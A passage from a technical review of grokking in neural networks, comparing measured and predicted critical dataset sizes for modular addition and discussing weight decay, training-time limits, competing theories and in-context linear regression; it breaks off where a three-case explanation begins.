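In Varma and colleagues' experiments, the number of examples at which networks partly generalize depends on how training began. Networks that had already learned the rule and were then trained further on a subset of the data ended with a test accuracy of about 0.7 when the subset had around 800 to 1,000 examples. A network trained from scratch reached about 0.7 with around 2,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point and course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

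The two measurements can be compared with the estimates from λ for the same modulus:

| For p = 113 | Examples | Share of table |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from equal coefficients | 904 | 7.1% |
| Estimate from equal evidence | 1,383 | 10.8% |
| Test accuracy of about 0.7 after cutting back | 800–1,000 | 6.3–7.8% |
| Test accuracy of about 0.7 from scratch | about 2,000 | 15.7% |

The first estimate falls inside the lower range, but this may be chance. It extrapolates from Panickssery and Vaintrob's measurements on GELU networks with moduli no larger than 53, while Varma and colleagues trained transformers with a different loss. If the rule's λ is 4p instead of 8p, the estimates fall to 452 and 614, both below the measured range. The two solutions also may not be equally preferred at an accuracy of 0.7.

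The lower range is approximate. Varma and colleagues used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, with equal ratios between them and ten seeds at each size. The five intermediate sizes were therefore about 488, 610, 763, 955, and 1,194, and only 955 lies between 800 and 1,000. This spacing is too coarse to distinguish a threshold of 904 from one of 800 or 950.

The higher figure is probably the worse guide to which solution is preferred. The run with 1,532 examples eventually generalized, so that seed did not need 2,000. Varma and colleagues also report that at small dataset sizes, networks that started from the rule always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random parameters, so training from scratch had evidently not found the best solution available.

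Cutting back the dataset may also give a biased figure, in the opposite direction. If a network loses the rule slowly, it could still have the rule on a subset where memorizing is preferred. The true point of equal preference, if there is one, would then lie between the two measurements, as the estimate of 1,383 does.

### Replications and the effect of width

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the training from scratch with narrower transformers. They kept the same modulus, varied the training set between 2,000 and 4,000 examples, and used 11 seeds for each combination of width and training set size. All the networks quickly fit their training sets, but those of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples for near-perfect test accuracy, and those of width 32 about 4,000.

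Huang and colleagues also observed semi-grokking at every width, over an interval of about 1,000 examples, which is far wider than the few examples over which the posterior should switch. However, they computed the interval from averages over seeds, and if half the networks generalize and half memorize, the average test accuracy is intermediate even though no single network's accuracy is. Averaging does not explain everything, though, because they also show an individual width-32 network that semi-grokked on 3,000 examples.

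They use "ungrokking" for networks that memorize from the start and never generalize, such as a width-32 network trained on 2,600 examples. Training such networks does not replicate the experiment in which a network learns the rule and then loses it.

If the rule's λ grew in proportion to width, wider networks should need more data, but Huang and colleagues found that they needed less. In the disagreement about λ, this result fits better with Panickssery and Vaintrob's finding that network size has little effect on it, although that finding alone would not predict that wider networks need less data. Wider networks may also learn the rule faster, and an experiment that trains from scratch cannot distinguish this from a preference for the rule.

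A different experiment shows why the efficiency argument does not require a falling norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition. For p = 59, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) also found similar norms at grokking across five networks of the same width, and interpreted them as a threshold the norm must reach.

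Truong and colleagues tested that interpretation by resetting the norm to a chosen value after every training step. The networks grokked at every value tested, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. Raising the fixed norm by 10% of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the delay. These results are evidence against the idea that grokking requires a particular norm. They are compatible with circuit efficiency, because at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and so a lower loss.

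### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection is that some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and accept that it makes the account incomplete.

The evidence differs between networks. In a typical run, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they removed weight decay from a one-layer transformer, and the network did not appear to form the generalizing circuit. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning several tasks at once grokked slowly with weak decay and did not grok without any. But in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its norm increased.

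Failure to grok within a fixed time does not show that weight decay is necessary. For addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that generalization is suppressed below a weight decay of about 1.0, however long training lasts. But its experiments count a network as not grokking if it takes more than 150,000 steps. They show that weight decay has a strong effect on speed, which Varma and colleagues also expect, but they cannot rule out later generalization.

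Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent may favor the generalizing circuit even without an explicit penalty. Weight decay would add to this preference, which would explain why weaker decay slows grokking without always preventing it. Dmitry makes a similar suggestion in conversation with Kaarel, calling it a myth that modular addition needs explicit regularization, having seen well-designed networks generalize immediately without it. Dmitry would count this implicit preference as part of efficiency, because a network that starts with a low norm takes fewer steps to reach nearby low-norm solutions.

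For the explicit case, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that in the limit of small weight decay, training first settles on a set of critical points of the loss and then drifts slowly along it toward a lower norm. The drift begins after a time of order 1/α. This matches the idea that weak decay mainly changes how long the process takes, but the theorem does not show that the drift ends at the rule.

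A rising norm is harder to reconcile with the reply about implicit preferences. Under cross-entropy without weight decay, the norm tends to rise whichever circuit is stronger, so a rise is little evidence about efficiency. But Kumar and colleagues used squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets. If a network has already reached those targets on its training set and its norm still rises as it generalizes, the generalizing solution is not the one with the lower norm at equal outputs, and some other preference must explain the change.

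That preference can involve quantities other than the ordinary norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with penalties on the sum of the absolute parameter values and on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Varma and colleagues' theorem covers the first penalty but not the second. Their general argument could apply to both, as long as the penalized quantity grows with N when the network memorizes and stays constant when it learns the rule.

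Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, challenge both the role of the parameter norm and the data threshold. They trained one transformer on 35% of the table for p = 113, then used its output probabilities as additional training targets for a second network learning p = 107. The second network generalized from 20% of its table, even without weight decay and while its norm rose. Without the additional targets, it failed to generalize in 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

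The critical threshold that Singh and colleagues report, 25% of the table, is probably a limit on what a network learns in a given time. They describe generalization below it as impossible without such help, but Varma and colleagues' network generalized from 1,532 examples of a larger table after millions of passes. That is fewer than the roughly 2,290 examples in 20% of the table for p = 107. The additional targets also change the training loss, so a solution that stores only the correct answers fits the data less well than before. The experiment shows that networks can learn the rule without a falling norm, but it does not compare memorizing and generalizing solutions that fit the same targets equally well.

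## How the threshold varies with the modulus, the task and the training time

If the rule's λ is proportional to p, the share of the table that a network needs should fall by more than half between p = 53 and p = 113. Varma and colleagues used one modulus in their main experiments, so their results cannot test this prediction. Other groups have trained networks from scratch on different amounts of data, and some of these groups used many moduli. The thresholds they found differ, partly because they stopped training at different points and defined success differently.

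### Thresholds for networks trained from scratch

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50%. With 2,000 examples, it reached about 100% after roughly 3,500 steps. With much more data, it took about 500 steps, no longer than the network needed to fit the training set. The threshold agrees with the roughly 2,000 examples that Varma and colleagues found for networks trained from scratch, and it is above both estimates based on λ for this modulus, 904 and 1,383.

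In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) used ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 instead of modular addition. They counted a + b and b + a as one example, which leaves 55 examples. Their model gives each number a trainable vector, adds the two vectors, and passes the sum to a network that outputs the answer. They considered a run successful if the vectors became almost evenly spaced along a line, which makes correct answers on unseen pairs possible. Within 10,000 training steps, this happened only when the training set contained more than about 40% of the examples.

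Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of different moduli, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained a two-layer transformer at 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 15% to 80%, with 50 seeds for each combination. A second set of runs covered six primes from 149 to 397, with fractions from 36% to 46% in steps of one percentage point.

Bi and colleagues did not use test accuracy to locate the threshold. They gave each trained network unseen inputs and compared the variation of its hidden activations along the five strongest directions with the variation along all the others. The logarithm of this ratio, m, rises when the network comes to rely on a few periodic features. For each modulus and training fraction they calculated

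U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets denote an average over seeds. Physicists use ratios of this kind to find phase transitions, because the curves for systems of different sizes cross near the critical point. Here the curves for different moduli crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.418 in the second.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied a transformer with 11,856 parameters on tasks such as (ab + cd) mod 7, where a, b, c and d are single digits. There are 10,000 possible inputs whatever the modulus. A run counted as successful if its best test accuracy reached 70%. The networks started from a model that had been trained briefly on web text, though that model scored no better than chance on standard tests.

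| Study | Task | Training length | Measure of success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ordinary addition, 55 pairs | up to 10,000 steps | evenly spaced vectors | about 40% |
| Zhu and colleagues | addition, p = 113 | about 3,500 steps at the threshold | test accuracy near 100% | 12–16% |
| Bi and colleagues | addition, p = 53 to 397 | up to 40,000 steps | crossing of the U curves | 39–42% |
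| Ootani | (ab + cd) mod 7, 9 or 10 | up to 1,200–1,500 passes | best test accuracy of 70% | about 10% to 40% |

Even for one modulus, the threshold depends on the network. Truong and colleagues found that their two-layer networks generalized from 30% of the table for p = 59, which is 1,044 examples. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that a ReLU network trained on slightly more examples (1,116) for almost the same task (p = 61) did not reach near-perfect accuracy. The threshold also depends on how the table is encoded. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) finds that one of two encodings for p = 97 needs a larger training fraction than the other.

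### The critical fraction at different moduli

The best evidence that the critical fraction falls as the modulus grows comes from Tian's experiments in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. Tian trained two-layer networks with 2,048 hidden units and averaged the results over 20 seeds. The share of the table that the networks needed to generalize closely followed a curve proportional to (log p)/p for prime moduli, composite moduli, and tables that combine several smaller additions.

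The ReLU networks provide weaker support. They were trained on 30% of the table at each of seven moduli from 61 to 149, and all three seeds exceeded 99% test accuracy at every modulus except 61. The next modulus was 73, where 30% of the table is about 1,599 examples. If the critical fraction falls with p, it could drop below 30% between p = 61 and p = 73. But a constant fraction just below 30% could also explain the failure at p = 61, if the transition is less sharp for small tables.

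Nanda and colleagues saw a similar trend but did not measure a threshold. Their network for p = 53 grokked with a weight decay of 5, and their network for p = 401 generalized without delay. The network for p = 113 grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the table, more slowly with less data.

Bi and colleagues found the opposite. The crossing points in their runs showed no significant drift with p, which is what one would expect if the network needed a constant share of the table. The difference from the estimates based on λ is large:

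| p | Equal coefficients | Equal evidence | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 424 | 700 | about 1,100 |
| 397 | 3,176 | about 4,460 | about 65,900 |

At p = 53, the measured number is 1.6 to 2.6 times the estimates, a gap that uncertainty about the constants could explain. At p = 397, it is 15 to 21 times the estimates, so no fixed correction to the rule's λ can account for both gaps.

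Some networks, however, have generalized on modular addition from well below the fraction of about 0.4. Manir and Rupa trained networks to grok on 20% of the table for p = 97, a modulus that Bi and colleagues also used. They chose this fraction because their networks generalized without the usual delay when given more data. Networks trained on 12% to 16% of the table for p = 113 have also generalized. The constant fraction must therefore depend on the network, the training, or the statistic that Bi and colleagues used.

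The limit on training length could hide a fall in the critical fraction as the modulus grows. Bi and colleagues trained for up to 40,000 steps at every modulus, using batches of 512 examples. With 40% of the table as training data, that is at least 13,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397. If networks need many passes to generalize, the larger moduli were at a disadvantage.

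Bi and colleagues also found that the transition becomes sharper as p increases. They looked at how much m varies between seeds at its most variable point, and a description in which this variation keeps growing with p fit much better than one in which it levels off. This trend is consistent with the Bayesian argument, in which a few examples are enough to change the preferred solution. But neighboring fractions in the second set of runs are about 1,576 examples apart at p = 397, which is too coarse to distinguish a change over a few examples from one over hundreds.

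### How a limited training time raises the threshold

Networks take longer to generalize when they have less data. If every run stops after the same number of steps, networks with small training sets will therefore fail to generalize, even if all of them eventually would have. The measured threshold is then the size of the smallest training set on which a network generalizes before the run stops.

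Kataria measured how quickly the time rises in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*. The study covers 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay for networks with two hidden layers. For the 297 runs that generalized, the best fit has the generalization time proportional to

f^(−2.04),

where f is the training fraction, with a standard error of 0.12 on the exponent. Doubling the data cuts the time by a factor of about four, while doubling the width cuts it by only about 1.2. The fit with all four settings explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

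Suppose a network takes 10,000 steps to generalize from half the table. By this law it takes about 65,000 steps with 20% of the table and 267,000 with 10%. The smallest fraction from which it generalizes within B steps is

0.5 × (10,000/B)^(1/2.04).

| Steps allowed | Apparent threshold |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 36% |
| 40,000 | 25% |
| 150,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

The network in this example has no true threshold, since it generalizes from any amount of data if it trains for long enough. But any limit on training time produces an apparent threshold, and quadrupling the time limit roughly halves that threshold.

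The law may not extend to small training sets, for two reasons. Kataria used training fractions of 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%, so applying the law at 10% is an extrapolation. The fit also leaves out the 59 completed runs that did not generalize within 150,000 steps. If many of these had small training sets, leaving them out makes the time to generalize appear to rise less steeply than it does as the training set shrinks. Kataria also fitted a model that includes these runs as not having generalized yet, and it still shows slower generalization with less data.

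Near the threshold, the training time needed to generalize can rise much more steeply as the dataset shrinks. Power and colleagues measured a rise of 40 to 50% for each percentage point of data removed, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about −9 to −11. With an exponent of −10, quadrupling the training time lowers the apparent threshold by only 13%, for example from 28% to 24%. A threshold that hardly moves with longer training may therefore reflect a very steep rise in the time needed rather than a true limit.

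Some reported failures are probably unfinished runs. Zhu and colleagues saw their network fail with 1,500 examples, but one of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized from 1,532 examples of the same table after about 18 million passes. Liu and colleagues classify a run as "memorization" if training accuracy exceeds 90% within 100,000 steps but test accuracy does not, so this category includes networks that would have generalized at step 200,000. Truong and colleagues report that apparent failures in their experiments with fixed parameter norms were runs that needed more time than the limit allowed.

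A training limit could also explain why Bi and colleagues found the same fraction at every modulus. If the generalization time depends on the fraction of the table and not on p, a fixed number of steps gives the same apparent threshold for all p. Under Kataria's exponent, training ten times as long would lower the apparent threshold from 39% to about 13%, whereas a true critical fraction would stay at 39%.

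The evidence does not clearly support the assumption about time. Kataria used one modulus for addition and another for division, so we cannot tell from the data whether time depends on the fraction or on the number of examples. Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalization at p = 401, which suggests that models generalize sooner on larger tables. If so, a fixed limit on training time would make the threshold fall as p grows. But Bi and colleagues trained in small batches, which meant fewer passes through the data at large p, and this would raise the threshold.

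Experimenters could settle this by measuring the threshold under several limits on training time. If the threshold approaches a positive value as the limit grows, networks trained on a smaller fraction of the table do not generalize, however long they train. So far, the long runs for p = 113 show only that this value, if it exists, can be lower than 12% of the table for some seeds.

### The task and the number of possible answers

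Bi and colleagues also tried subtraction and multiplication on their first grid. In an earlier version of their analysis, the critical fractions were 0.411 for addition, 0.431 for multiplication and 0.465 for subtraction. Addition and multiplication are symmetric, so an answer for (a, b) also gives the answer for (b, a), which could reduce the data the network needs. But the crossing points for each operation vary by 0.057 to 0.071, which is more than the differences between the operations.

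Ootani's results are harder to reconcile with the argument for a critical dataset size, which predicts that more possible answers lower the threshold if the cost of the rule stays the same. In Ootani's runs the threshold rose instead:

| Task | 5% of inputs | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab + cd) mod 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
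| (ab + cd) mod 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Ootani ran ten seeds per condition. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs generalized for (ab + cd) mod 8, but only four did for mod 10. For (a + b)(c + d), ten runs generalized for mod 8 and three for mod 10. With 3,000 examples, at least nine of ten runs generalized in every condition. The modulus thus mattered much more than the form of the expression, but only near the threshold.

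The threshold may rise with the modulus because the rule's λ also rises. This is plausible, since the measured λ for addition grows in proportion to p. If the threshold is 1,000 examples for mod 7, the comparison of evidence implies that the rule's λ is about 280. Growth in proportion to the modulus would raise λ to about 400 for mod 10, but the threshold to only about 1,250. To reach the observed 2,000 to 4,000, λ would have to be 2.2 to 3.9 times as large as for mod 7, although the modulus is only 1.4 times as large. If λ grew with the square of the modulus, the threshold would come close to the lower end of that range. Nobody has estimated λ for these tasks, so this explanation remains possible but untested.

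Changing the modulus also changes which inputs are equivalent, as well as the number of possible answers. The inputs are always the digits 0 to 9, so for mod 7 the digits 7, 8 and 9 are equivalent to 0, 1 and 2. When the network trains on 10% of the inputs, about 39% of the unseen inputs for mod 7 match a training example if equivalent digits are treated as the same, compared with about 10% for mod 9 and none for mod 10. A network that learns which digits are equivalent can answer these inputs from memory, which makes the tasks with a smaller modulus easier. Ootani notes a related effect in a smaller task, (ab + c) mod M with 1,000 inputs. With 60% of the inputs used for training, all ten runs succeeded for M up to 8, and three of ten succeeded for M = 10. But with 30%, all ten runs failed for M = 5 and all ten succeeded for M = 6. Ootani attributes this difference to whether the modulus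 divides the range of ten digits evenly.

The study's small size limits confidence in these results, since three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate below 40%. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters rounding errors, 49 of 300 seeds switched between success and failure, although the overall success rate barely changed. Training lasted for a fixed number of passes in batches of 16, so a run with 1,000 examples had a quarter as many steps as a run with 4,000. The default weight decay was also far from the best value. On plain addition modulo 10, with 80% of the table used for training, 27% of runs generalized at the default setting and 90% did with ten times as much decay.

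Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers to tell positive from negative film reviews and found that wider networks needed more data to reach 80% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for modular addition, so the effect of width in arithmetic can't be assumed to carry over to other tasks. "Generalizing solution" also means something different for film reviews, because a review's sentiment does not follow an exact rule, and the best test accuracy in one example was about 87%.

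### Too few examples to determine a representation

Liu and colleagues argue that a threshold arises because a training set below a certain size does not contain enough information to determine how the network should represent the numbers. This explanation does not depend on the relative complexity of the memorizing and generalizing solutions.

In their network, suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. Both have the answer 14. If the second part of the network gives different answers for different inputs, it must receive the same input in both cases, so

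E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉,

where Eᵢ is the vector for the number i. Every pair of training examples with the same sum gives an equation like this. With enough equations, the only solution has the vectors evenly spaced on a line, and the network can then answer unseen pairs. With too few, many irregular arrangements also fit.

Liu and colleagues calculated how often random training sets determine the spacing and found a sharp rise near 40% for the numbers 0 to 9. A simple count gives the same figure. Each coordinate has p unknown positions for the numbers and s for the different sums that occur in the training set. Each example supplies one equation. The starting point and the spacing of the line always remain free, so determining everything else requires at least

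N = p + s − 2

examples. A random set of 22 pairs contains about 13.7 different sums on average, so for p = 10 the right side is about 21.7. The equations can first be sufficient at about 22 of the 55 pairs, which is 40%.

The theory also explains why generalization slows down near the threshold. Liu and colleagues model the vectors as moving to reduce the errors in these equations. How fast the vectors become evenly spaced depends on the direction in which the errors shrink most slowly. Below the threshold, the speed in some direction is zero, so the vectors never become evenly spaced. Just above it, the speed is small, and it increases with more data. In this account, unlike in the worked example with Kataria's law, some models never generalize, however long they train.

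For modular addition, the vectors can be evenly spaced on a circle but not on a line, because 0 comes after p − 1. The equations then apply to angles. With p angles for the numbers and p for the answers, about 2p examples are needed. A random sample must also include every number at least once, which takes roughly (p/2) ln p examples. For p = 113, these figures are about 226 and 267, or around 2% of the table. If this extension is right, the number of examples needed grows somewhere between p and p log p. But networks trained from scratch fail to generalize in a normal training time with 1,000 or 1,500 examples. A shortage of equations could explain these failures on its own only if the network used its examples much less efficiently than assumed here.

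### Learning with fixed features and with trained ones

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, derive different numbers of examples needed to generalize in two stages of training. Early on, a wide network behaves almost like a kernel method, with hidden features that stay close to their random starting values. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a method cannot generalize well in modular addition unless it is trained on at least a constant fraction of the addition table.

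Later in training, the hidden features change. Mohamadi and colleagues show that networks with one hidden layer of squaring units then need only about p^(5/3) examples to generalize, up to constants and logarithms, if they fit the training set and their weights stay within a certain bound. The required share of the table falls as p^(−1/3). In this account, generalization is delayed because the network fits the data in the first stage and generalizes in the second. The explanation doesn't depend on comparing the complexity of a memorizing and a generalizing solution.

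The constant fraction that Bi and colleagues found resembles the result for fixed features. But their networks did change their internal features, a change that the statistic m measures, so the similar scaling is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

Huang and Li (2025) prove more general limits in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*. For many kinds of two-layer network, any solution that fits the training set will generalize if the number of examples is well above the width times p, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This is of little use for the networks used to study grokking, because with 512 hidden units and p = 113 the width times p is about 57,900, and the table has only 12,769 cells. If the hidden units compute sines and the width does not grow with p, the number of examples that suffices is proportional to p.

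Their lower limit is more useful here. A training method that treats the p answers as interchangeable labels needs at least a number of examples proportional to p. Common optimizers such as Adam treat them this way when the output weights start at random. For p = 113, a random set of 113 cells from the table leaves out about 41 answers, and the training data don't determine which unused label belongs to which missing sum. The critical fraction therefore cannot fall faster than 1/p for large p, and the fraction implied by the estimate N* = 8p falls at exactly that rate.

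### Whether good features remain local optima

Tian offers a third explanation, based on the features each hidden unit learns. The output layer first fits the training set using random features. The training signal then pushes each hidden unit to increase its energy, a measure of how strongly the unit's activity is related to the correct answers. Early in this stage, the units do not affect one another.

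For the full table and squaring units, Tian proves that the energy has a local maximum for every frequency, and that for an odd modulus there are no others. A unit that reaches any of these maxima learns a wave that is useful for the rule. When some cells are missing, Tian proves that about p log p random examples are enough to preserve the useful maxima. With much less data, these maxima can disappear, and units can learn features that fit only the training cells. In an extreme case, where every training example has the same answer, Tian shows that the only maxima are memorizing ones.

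In this explanation, the generalizing solution can be simpler than the memorizing one and still be out of reach, because training moves no unit toward the features that solution needs. The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples but does not prove that networks fail with fewer, and its prediction for other tasks suggests that this number can be far too high. Features of dimension d need about d² times as many examples. For reorderings of five objects, all the useful features but one have dimension 4 to 6, so the bound is at least 16 times as high as for addition with 120 numbers. Addition modulo 113 already takes 12% to 16% of the table from scratch, and 16 times that is more than a whole table. Yet the networks of Power and colleagues learned the reorderings from 25 to 30% of the table.

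### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in how the required number of examples grows with p. The table shows the fraction each would require at larger moduli if the threshold were 39% at p = 53.

| Explanation | Growth of the number of examples | p = 113 | p = 397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, equal coefficients | p | 18% | 5% |
| Complexity, equal evidence | about p^0.9 | 17% | 4% |
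| Good features remain local optima | p log p | 22% | 8% |
| Enough equations for a representation | between p and p log p | 18–22% | 5–8% |
| Trained features, bounded weights | p^(5/3) | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed features | p² | 39% | 39% |

Measurements at p = 397 could easily distinguish a threshold of 5% from one of 20% or 39%, provided the networks train for long enough. The second set of runs by Bi and colleagues did not go below 36% at that modulus, so it could not have detected success at 5%. Distinguishing growth proportional to p from growth proportional to p log p is much harder. Tian's measurements follow p log p, but a curve proportional to p with a different constant would look similar over a limited range of moduli, and a limit on training time could change the shape of either curve.

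The way the threshold scales therefore can't show on its own whether a crossing in complexity causes it. Ungrokking is evidence against the idea that the threshold comes only from having too few equations, because networks that ungrok had already learned a good representation. It is consistent with Tian's account, in which removing data also removes the maxima that held the useful features in place.

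A direct test would vary N at a fixed p and estimate λ for both kinds of solution. If the generalizing solution's advantage becomes large enough to outweigh the constant terms at the same N where networks begin to generalize, complexity is a good explanation for the threshold. If the generalizing solution already has a much lower free energy at an N where networks still memorize, the training process is keeping them from reaching it.

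Another test would compare tables with the same number of possible answers. Addition modulo 120 and composing reorderings of five objects both have 14,400 cells and 120 possible answers, so the minimum information needed to store an arbitrary example is the same in both. Tian's bound differs between them by a factor of at least 16. Under the complexity argument, the thresholds should differ only as much as the free energies of the two rules. One can estimate λ for each rule from networks that have learned it.

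## A case where memorizing lowers the loss: in-context regression

In one regression task, researchers varied the number of things to memorize without changing the network, and estimated λ for both the memorizing and generalizing solutions. Unlike in modular addition, memorizing gives a lower training loss than generalizing in this task.

### Two ways to infer a hidden rule

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of the task with a limited supply of rules. Each rule t and each input x is a list of eight numbers. The answer is y = t · x plus random noise, where t · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A transformer is given 16 pairs of inputs and answers that all follow one rule, and it predicts each answer from its input and the earlier pairs.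 The transformer's parameters stay fixed during this process, so it has to infer the rule from the sequence, which is called in-context learning.

Before training, the experimenter draws a pool of M rules from a Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence uses a rule from the pool, with new inputs and new noise, so no sequence repeats, but each rule appears many times. The test uses new rules from the same Gaussian.

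Memorizing here means storing the pool. The discrete minimum-mean-square-error predictor (dMMSE) compares every stored rule tₘ with the pairs seen so far, then averages the rules, with more weight on those that fit well:

t̂ = Σₘ aₘtₘ / Σₘ aₘ, where aₘ = exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − tₘ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum over j covers the pairs seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor has a lower expected loss on sequences from the pool.

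Ridge regression ignores the pool. It looks for a rule that fits the pairs and has small entries:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their answers, and I is the identity matrix. This is the best predictor for new rules from the Gaussian.

Suppose each rule is a single number and the pool contains only the rules 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.125, and a new rule of 0.4 produces the pair x = 1, y = 0.4. The memorizing predictor estimates the rule as 0.997, because 1 fits much better than −1. Ridge regression estimates 0.36. After ten such pairs, ridge regression estimates 0.395, while the memorizing predictor estimates 1.

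The memorizing predictor does better on rules from the pool because it only needs to tell M rules apart. With eight numbers per rule and the same noise, each of the first few pairs rules out roughly nine in ten of the wrong rules, so four pairs are nearly always enough to identify one rule among 362. After four pairs, ridge regression has no information about the rule in four of the eight directions, so its expected squared error is at least 4 above the noise. For a pool of 32,768 rules, six pairs are usually enough, and ridge regression's error after six pairs is still at least 2 above the noise. The benefit of memorizing therefore shrinks slowly as the pool grows.

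### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on pools of different sizes. With up to about 64 rules in the pool, it behaved like the memorizing predictor. With larger pools it came closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

To find a threshold, they increased the number of training sequences for each pool size. More sequences moved the network away from ridge regression when the pool was below a certain size, and closer to it when the pool was larger. The threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768) for this network, and between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a smaller one. For the smaller network, it stayed the same when they trained four times as long.

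Weight decay lowered the threshold, whereas Varma and colleagues found that in modular addition its strength hardly affected the critical dataset size. Making the smaller network wider or deeper raised the threshold, which suggests that a larger network can memorize a larger pool.

### How λ changes with the size of the pool

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on pools of M rules, from M = 1 to M = 2¹⁵, and on an unlimited supply of rules. The networks all had the same design and starting parameters. Each trained without weight decay for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or about 154 million sequences.

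Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 or 256 rules ended between the two, and their loss was still falling slowly when training stopped. The threshold between these outcomes is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found, but their network had more, narrower layers and their data had more noise.

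For pools of 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose as the network memorized. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge" and record the step at which the error on new rules was lowest.

| Rules in the pool, M | Behavior at the end of training | Step with lowest error on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | memorizing | 1,860 |
| 32 | memorizing | 3,180 |
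| 128 | memorizing | 14,700 |
| 256 | in between | 29,700 |
| 512 | ridge regression | 34,400 |
| 4,096 | ridge regression | 150,000 |

They then estimated λ for the trained networks with the sampling method of Lau and colleagues. Networks trained on small pools represent the memorizing solution, and networks trained on large pools represent ridge regression. For the memorizing solution, λ̂ rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the pool sizes where the detour first appeared. The detour was partial at 6 and 8 rules and clear from 16. λ̂ stopped rising above M = 32, although the networks still memorized pools of up to 128 rules. For large pools, λ̂ settled at the value for an unlimited supply of rules.

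The rise and the crossing support the premise that λ grows with the number of items memorized. They are better evidence for it than the estimates from random addition tables, because the number of possible answers and the size of the network stayed fixed as the number of memorized items changed. Carroll and colleagues also kept the sampler's temperature and pull the same at every M.

The evidence that the generalizing solution has a constant λ is less complete, because it comes only from pools large enough for the network to stay near ridge regression. No network trained on a small pool ends at ridge regression, so for small pools Carroll and colleagues use the value measured with unlimited rules.

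The plateau above M = 32 conflicts with steady growth. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may only approximate the memorizing predictor. The sampler may also explain the plateau, because an error in one stored rule affects only one in every M sequences. As the pool grows, the loss curves less strongly in the direction of each stored number, so the sampler takes longer to spread out in that direction.

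An idealized network shows how large this effect could be. Suppose it stores each rule in eight parameters of its own and always looks up the right one. Changing one of these parameters by δ raises the average squared error by δ²/M. The exact λ for storage is then 4M, since each parameter adds 1/2. Carroll and colleagues ran chains of 4,000 steps with a step size of 0.00005 and nβ = 30, and discarded the first 2,500 steps. In the idealized network, such chains would give:

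| M | Exact λ for storage | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 22 |
| 32 | 128 | 34 |
| 128 | 512 | 38 |

The estimate nearly stops growing at about M = 32, as in the experiment, although the true coefficient keeps rising. Real networks don't store rules this neatly, so the agreement on where the plateau starts may be a coincidence. But Carroll and colleagues also report that the chains had not fully settled for the final networks with small pools, which are the networks that represent memorizing. Longer chains would show whether the plateau is real.

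### Why ridge regression comes first

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free energy, which adds n times the loss to λ log n. They distinguish three cases:

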